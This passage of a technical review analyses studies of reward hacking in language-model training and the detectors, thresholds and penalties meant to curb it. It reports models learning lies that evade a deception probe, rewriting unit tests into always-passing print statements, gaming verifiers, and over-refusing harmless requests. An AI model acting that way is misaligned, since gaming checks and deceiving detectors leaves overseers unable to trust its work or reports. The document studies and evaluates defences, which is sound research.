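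Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gave different results. It trains the policy on fixed pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely, and never scores new answers from the policy. Deception stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates and rose gradually as the rate fell. At a true positive rate of 82%, 15% of answers were lies. At about 90%, fewer than 10% were lies, even with a very weak KL penalty.

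Cundy and Gleave attribute the contrast to exploration. With reinforcement learning, the policy can find and repeat a successful lie, whereas with DPO it has only one pair per question to learn from. A developer with a reasoning detector might therefore be safer scoring a fixed set of solutions once than scoring fresh ones at every step. But the developer would lose some of the benefit of exploration, and repeating the process with new solutions would bring back some of the risk.

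They also tried removing the expensive reviewer, so that a truthful answer flagged by mistake received −1. With 60,000 truthful and 60,000 deceptive answers, an 80% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate, removing the reviewer would save 48,600 reviews. The policies were mostly honest at true positive rates of 80–90%, but deception increased again between 90% and 100%, where false alarms became common. These results are preliminary, and one policy at 95% accounts for much of the concern. They still suggest that a developer who trusts every alarm can set the threshold too strictly, which matters for reasoning rewards because usually nobody reviews the alarms.

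### Comparing the three thresholds

The three main studies put their thresholds to different uses:

| Study | What the threshold limited | What the detector used | What else the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | The loss of reflective words | Four words and the response length | Correct answers and length |
| Gao, Xu and colleagues (Clip) | The reward for well-scored steps | The question and the steps so far | Correct answers |
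| Cundy and Gleave | The lies that labelling missed | Activations, with truth labels for 5% of the data | Whether answers contradicted the background |

Delta has no cut-off, but limits the total by making the intermediate scores cancel.

Only Cundy and Gleave measured the property their detector was meant to recognise. They classified the trained policies' answers with GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time. They had no measure of whether honest answers were also helpful. Deng and colleagues, and Gao, Xu and colleagues, measured whether answers were correct, but did not measure whether a policy became better at finding its own mistakes.

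The detectors also differed in how much a better threshold could have helped. Cundy and Gleave's probe separated lies from truthful answers well, so a stricter threshold caught many more lies. A word count catches no empty checks that use the right words, wherever its floor is set, so a developer who uses one can't reach the 90% true positive rate that Cundy and Gleave recommend.

The planted-error test described earlier could show whether Deng and colleagues' floor preserved checking or only the word "wait". The floor would have preserved only the word if the model trained with it wrote "wait" more often than the model trained without it but repaired no more errors.

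## Experiments with thresholds, penalties and detectors updated during training

The researchers in those experiments kept the thresholds fixed while the policy changed. A direct test of an adaptive threshold would train the same policy twice against the same detector of reasoning, once with a fixed threshold and once with a threshold that the program keeps recomputing. It would also measure how well the policy finds and repairs errors, separately from the detector's score. The studies below each cover part of this test. They change a threshold, a penalty weight, a list of criteria or the detector itself, mostly on tasks other than reasoning, so their evidence is indirect.

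### Gaming that retreats and returns

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, on programming problems. The models could edit the function that tested their solutions, though the prompt never suggested it. An attempt earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test, so a model could earn 3.5 either by solving the problem or by rewriting the tests.

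With no defence in place, the models gamed the tests early in training, mostly stopped, and then started again. In about the first ten steps, they rewrote the tests in many attempts but still failed, because the new tests contained real checks that their own code couldn't pass. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements that always pass, and this soon became the dominant behaviour. Both models showed this pattern with five random seeds.

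If a developer had introduced a defence at step 10 and ended the run at step 20, gaming would have fallen by the same amount as in a matched run without the defence. Without that comparison, the developer would have credited the defence with the fall.

Wu and Tang attribute the models' return to gaming to a shortage of reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding correct solutions and never returned to gaming, but the weaker Llama model did. Lowering the cap on how many correct solutions could contribute to each update from 50 to 10 made both models return to gaming sooner. If this carries over to reasoning rewards, a defence that works on easy problems may still fail on hard ones, where real checking seldom leads to a right answer.

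### A cut-off at the group's average

Wu and Tang also propose a defence that is close to a literal adaptive threshold. Its detector is a direction in the model's activations. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming, in which one speaker takes a shortcut and the other does the job properly. In one pair, the first speaker closes support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the second fixes the problem. The direction is the average difference in activations over 60 of the pairs, and an attempt's shortcut score s is how far its activations lie along that direction. The score separated attempts that rewrote the tests from the others with an AUROC of 0.97.

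The program then compares each score with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

z = (s − group mean) / group standard deviation

Only attempts above the group's average pay a penalty. It takes one of two forms:

- subtracted: reward − α × z
- multiplied: reward × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which rises from 0.5 at the average towards 1. The main experiments set α to 2. (According to the paper, s comes from the last token of the prompt, where all attempts at a problem would have the same score. Presumably this means the last token of the attempt.)

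The two forms behave very differently as gaming spreads. Suppose every attempt that rewrites the tests succeeds and has the same high shortcut score, and every other attempt has the same low one. In a group of 16, rewriting the tests would then earn:

| Attempts that rewrite the tests | z | Subtracted penalty | Multiplied penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 3.87 | −4.25 | −3.36 |
| 8 of 16 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −1.62 |
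| 15 of 16 | 0.26 | 2.98 | −0.45 |

An honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5. Gaming raises the group's average, so the more attempts do it, the less the subtracted penalty lowers each one's reward. Once half the group rewrites the tests, rewriting them earns three times as much as an honest failure. The multiplied penalty still discourages gaming when α is 2, because the factor is negative for every attempt above the average. When α is 1, the factor stays positive, and rewriting the tests would earn 0.94 if half the group did it. This fits the Phi-4-mini result, where the rate of gaming dropped from 84.0% to 24.9% when α rose from 1 to 2.

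The table shows results after 200 steps. "Gaming" is the share of attempts in which the model rewrote the tests when it could, and "solved" is the share of problems it solved when it couldn't rewrite them.

| Training | Phi-4-mini, gaming | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama, gaming | Llama, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a judging model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
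| Subtracted penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplied penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests never editable in training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplied penalty limited gaming within the run but did not prevent it. It needed no labelled examples of gaming, and reading a score from activations takes little compute. The judging model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, answered the same general question about every attempt throughout training and limited gaming nearly as well. No run combined the shortcut score with a fixed cut-off, so the results don't show whether moving the cut-off helped.

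A fixed cut-off would clearly be better when all 16 attempts rewrite the tests. About half would have shortcut scores below the group's average and still earn 3.5. Training then favours the attempts with the lowest scores, which teaches the policy to game the tests in ways the detector misses. A cut-off set in advance from honest attempts could penalise all 16.

Using the group's average as the threshold causes the opposite problem when every attempt is honest, because about half the correct solutions then lose their reward. This did surprisingly little harm when the models couldn't edit the tests. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the multiplied penalty and 15.2% without it. The penalty probably falls on correct solutions almost at random, so it adds noise without pushing the policy in any direction.

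Wu and Tang also found that training barely moved the shortcut direction, but they checked this on models trained without the penalty, so the detector may still need updating when the penalty is applied. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiments, the probe was accurate until the policy trained against it.

### A penalty weight that follows the estimated gaming

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a penalty controller to repair a model that has already learned to game its reward. The controller needs an estimate of how much of the model's reward comes from gaming. They build it in three steps:

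1. They train a network to pick out the repaired model's original answer from a set of five, where the other four come from the same model before reinforcement learning. This reverses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, by recovering a reward that would explain the change in the policy.
2. They split the network's score into a sum of contributions from separate features, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a few active features at a time.
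3. They take 100 to 500 labelled examples of gaming and mark the features that contribute far more to the reward there than usual, by at least two standard deviations.

The contribution of the marked features is the estimated gaming, h, and the rest is the clean reward. Training maximises the clean reward minus λ × h, and the controller keeps adjusting λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (average h − ceiling))

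The ceiling is typically 10–20% of the original model's average h. Suppose that average is 2.0, the ceiling is 0.3 and the step size is 0.5 (an invented value, since the paper gives none). The weight λ starts at 0. At the first update, the average is 1.7 above the ceiling, so λ rises to 0.85. If the policy's average then falls to 0.9, it is still 0.6 above the ceiling, and the second update raises λ to 1.15.

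For example, a padded answer might have a clean reward of 1.4 and an h of 1.5, and a plain answer a clean reward of 1.0 and an h of 0.1. Before the first update, the padded answer gets 1.4 and the plain one 1.0. After it, the padded answer gets 0.13 and the plain one 0.92. After the second update, the padded answer gets −0.33 and the plain one 0.89. If the average of h later dropped below 0.3, λ would start to fall again.

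Beigi and colleagues claim that this guarantees that gaming will stay below the ceiling once training converges, but they give no proof. Even if proven, the guarantee would cover only the estimate of gaming. It assumes that the marked features capture all the gaming, even as the policy changes, and that training converges. If the policy found a new way to game the reward, h could stay below the ceiling and λ could fall to zero while the gaming grew. The ceiling also applies to an average, so individual outputs can be far above it. Its level is rather arbitrary, because the paper's formula for h includes a constant unrelated to gaming.

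The experiments used a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and three kinds of gaming: exploiting a proxy for a known "gold" reward, padding answers, and refusing harmless requests. They include a comparison of fixed and adaptive weights:

| Repair | Gold reward | Answers both longer and worse | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 42% | 23.4% |
| Marked features removed from the reward | 4.21 | 21% | 10.8% |
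| Fixed penalty on marked features | 4.38 | 16% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive penalty on marked features | 4.35 | 15% | 8.8% |

The fixed and adaptive penalties performed equally well. Simply removing the marked features from the reward produced about four fifths of the improvement in the gold reward, so finding the right features mattered much more than how the penalty was set. All three repairs also used a controller on the KL penalty, which would have reduced the risk from a badly chosen fixed weight.

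With the adaptive penalty, the developer doesn't have to tune the weight by hand but still has to choose the ceiling. Retraining the model took 20 to 50 GPU-hours. The table describes finished models, so it doesn't show whether the gaming would have returned in a longer run.

For a reasoning reward, the labelled examples could be solutions with empty checks, and a few hundred would be feasible to collect. The estimate would detect the kinds of empty check in the sample, but a new kind that the policy produces later might activate other features.

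### Penalties written during the run

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for new kinds of gaming while the policy trains. Their method, Dynalize, keeps a reward model trained on human preferences as the main reward and subtracts penalties from it:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

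Every five steps, a large language model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent outputs and their reward model scores. It is also told which outputs scored above their group's average, since training will make those more likely. It looks for bad habits in these outputs and describes any new one as a penalty that a judge could apply to a single output. The habit must appear in outputs for at least two prompts, and a further check discards penalties that repeat an existing one. At most one new penalty is added to the list each time. A smaller model then checks every output against the whole list. A penalty is removed when no sampled output triggers it any more.

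The policy, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, trained for 200 steps on one of two tasks. In clinical counselling, it wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. In creative writing, it wrote short stories. Language models scored quality on two separate benchmarks.

Without penalties, the habits that the reward model favoured spread widely. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model's reasoning drifted too, although the reward model scored only the finished story. The share of reasoning texts that named the internet forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. Reasoning can therefore pick up strange habits from a reward that never scores it, and a developer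 could easily blame a reasoning detector for them wrongly.

GLM 5.2 found 20 habits in counselling, including stacked questions, menus of options and long explanations of why an exercise works. The final policy averaged more than four of these habits per reply without the penalties and fewer than two with the penalties.

### Delay or prevention

The counselling benchmark is scored from 1 to 6 and the writing benchmark from 0 to 100. In each task's run without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell from its peak.

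| | Counselling, no penalties | Counselling, penalties | Writing, no penalties | Writing, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| After 200 steps | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Fall | 0.32 | 0.12 | 4.1 | 1.6 |

With Baldo and colleagues' method, the benchmark peaked higher and then fell by a bit more than a third as much, which doesn't fully support their claim that the method stops the decline. Some of the remaining fall may be noise, because the highest of many checkpoint scores is partly due to luck. However, GLM 5.2 was still finding new habits near the end, so the policy had not run out of ways to raise its reward. Six of the 20 counselling penalties date from after step 150, the last from step 187.

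Five of those penalties, added between steps 25 and 177, concern unrequested explanations of how a technique or a symptom works. The policy may have kept producing new forms of the same habit. Or the check for duplicates may have been too lenient, in which case one short explanation could incur the 0.5 penalty several times, raising the total penalty on a single habit without anyone having decided to raise it.

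GLM 5.2 also scored both benchmarks and played the patient in the counselling one, so its scores might have been biased towards a policy shaped by its own criticisms. To test this, the researchers had two other models score the same counselling conversations. Both also gave the run with penalties higher scores, by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2.

A more serious concern is that one of the benchmark's five scales rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulas, which is what many of the penalties target. The penalties added 1.14 points on that scale and an average of 0.29 on the other four, which cover matters such as clinical accuracy and ethics. About half of the overall gain therefore comes from suppressing surface habits, though the gains on the other four scales suggest that the replies also got better.

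Early stopping is an alternative that needs far fewer resources. A developer with access to the benchmark could have kept the best checkpoint from the run without penalties. Compared with that checkpoint, the final model trained with penalties gains 0.11 points in counselling instead of 0.43, and 1.6 in writing instead of 5.7. The paper describes only one counselling run with penalties and one without, so the 0.11 gain may be due to chance variation between runs.

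No run used the finished list of penalties from the start. Such a run would help show how much of the benefit comes from updating the list and how much from having one. A fixed list might do better at first, because it could stop the known habits before they spread, and worse later, when the policy develops new ones.

Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prevent gaming from starting, because it can only detect what the policy already writes. Replies beginning with "Okay" multiplied just as fast with the method as without it until a penalty covered them. The list shows a penalty for this kind of filler at step 47. For a detector of reasoning, this delay may matter less than how easy the gaming is to detect. GLM 5.2 could detect "Okay" at the start of many replies, but it would have to determine whether a check did anything before it could identify the check as empty.

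The penalties needed no new human labels, since language models both wrote and applied them. Judging added the most compute, because a model about as large as the policy read about 100,000 outputs over 200 steps. The search for new habits ran only about 40 times and did not delay training.

### Retraining the reward model instead

Baldo and colleagues also used the list of habits to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs of counselling replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same prompt. The preferred reply triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original set of about 30,000 examples, trained a new reward model and started a new policy run with it.

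The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. GLM 5.2 found mostly different habits this time, so the repair seems to have worked on the old habits without preventing others. A standard accuracy test would have given no useful warning, since the old reward model was right on 78.5% of held-out preferences and the new one on 78.6%. Adding the evolving penalties to the new reward model again gave better results than using the reward model alone.

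This is fair evidence against a single repair between runs. It is less informative about a detector that the developer updates repeatedly during a run, as Shao and colleagues did with their proof verifier. The new labels were far from independent, since they combined the old reward model's scores with a language model's verdicts. No psychologist judged the new pairs, so any mistaken preference that GLM 5.2 failed to detect could pass into the new reward model.

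Baldo and colleagues also tried longer conversations as a remedy. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context, so it could mark down a repeated opening. The benchmark score still rose and then fell without penalties, and stayed high with them.

### Refreshing the patterns that earn a reward

In *Prototype Entropy Alignment*, Pan, Chen and colleagues update a detector of reasoning. The detector uses only where in a solution the model's next-token predictions were uncertain, not the words themselves. It computes the entropy of the prediction for each token, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. It then takes the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and calculates the share that falls in each tenth of the solution, which gives ten numbers. For example, if a solution has 1,000 tokens and 50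 of the 200 highest-entropy tokens fall in the third tenth, the third number is 0.25.

The researchers computed these profiles for good solutions by larger models and grouped similar ones into 15 patterns. To choose the solutions, they kept only problems that the larger models solved in at most half of 16 attempts, and took the solutions that a reward model called ArmoRM scored highest, with further checks by GPT-5 and people. Each pattern has a quality score, which is the average ArmoRM score of its solutions. During training, an output earns:

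- the quality score of the nearest pattern, if it is close enough to that pattern
- a fixed bonus, if it is far from every pattern but ArmoRM scores it above a threshold
- a penalty that grows with its distance from the nearest pattern, in all other cases

The program stores outputs that earn the bonus and from time to time regroups the patterns to include them. The distance and quality thresholds stay fixed, but the regrouping changes which profiles count as good.

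Mistakes in the labels are more dangerous here than in Dynalize, because new patterns mostly widen what earns a reward, whereas Dynalize's penalties narrow it. Suppose the policy finds a kind of text that ArmoRM overrates and that has an unusual profile. The text first earns the bonus, and its profile can then become a pattern. After that, any output with that profile can earn the pattern's quality score without ArmoRM judging it. Even a wrong solution with that profile earns the full score, because this part of the reward doesn't depend on the answer.

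Pan and colleagues describe the new patterns as critical for sustained improvement because they keep the policy from collapsing onto the initial set. This is different from keeping the detector accurate, since a policy could show many different profiles while each one became a poorer sign of sound reasoning. The strongest use they report combines this reward with an ordinary outcome check, which would limit the damage on problems with known answers. The updates run alongside training without interrupting it, so the main added computation is running ArmoRM on outputs with unfamiliar profiles.

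### Training a judge on the policy's own outputs

The labels are more trustworthy when they come from known answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) first use reinforcement learning to train a language model as a judge, on tasks where a program can check its verdict. They then train the policy, using the judge's comparisons of several answers as the reward. They report that a judge trained on the policy's own outputs worked better than one trained on other outputs, and better than judges that were only prompted, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

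This supports matching a detector to the policy it will score. However, the judge is trained before the policy, so the result doesn't show whether further updates to the judge would help once the policy starts to drift. The method also requires a second reinforcement-learning run and enough problems with known answers to train the judge.

The same paper also tests how accurate a fixed detector has to be. The policy, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, trained on problems with answers such as equations, sets and matrices. A correct answer can be written in many forms, so a verifier has to decide whether the policy's answer matches the known one. The table compares three verifiers, and its last column gives the policy's average accuracy over several mathematics and science benchmarks.

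| Verifier used as the reward | Agreement with human labels | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 13.3% |
| Rule-based program | 6% | 16.3% |
| Trained verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 95% | 31.8% |

The small trained verifier agreed with people far more often than the rule-based program did, yet training with it cut the policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 12.5% to 0.4%. The agreement figures exaggerate the difference between the verifier and the program, because all 168 test cases were ones on which the program and a strong judging model had disagreed. About one in six of the answers that the verifier accepted in that test was wrong, and training can lead a policy to produce more answers of that kind. The collapse looks like the policy gaming the verifier, though Aggarwal and colleagues draw only the broader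 conclusion that a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training.

When the policy trained on problems with simpler answers, mostly numbers, its accuracy was between 28.7% and 30.5% with all three verifiers. The quality of the verifier therefore mattered most when answers were hard to check.

GPT-OSS-120B produced the best result without any updates, which suggests trying a more capable fixed detector before updating a weak one. But it had a known answer to compare with, whereas a detector of empty checks has to decide from the solution alone whether a check verified anything. It is not clear that a larger model could do this as reliably under the same pressure.
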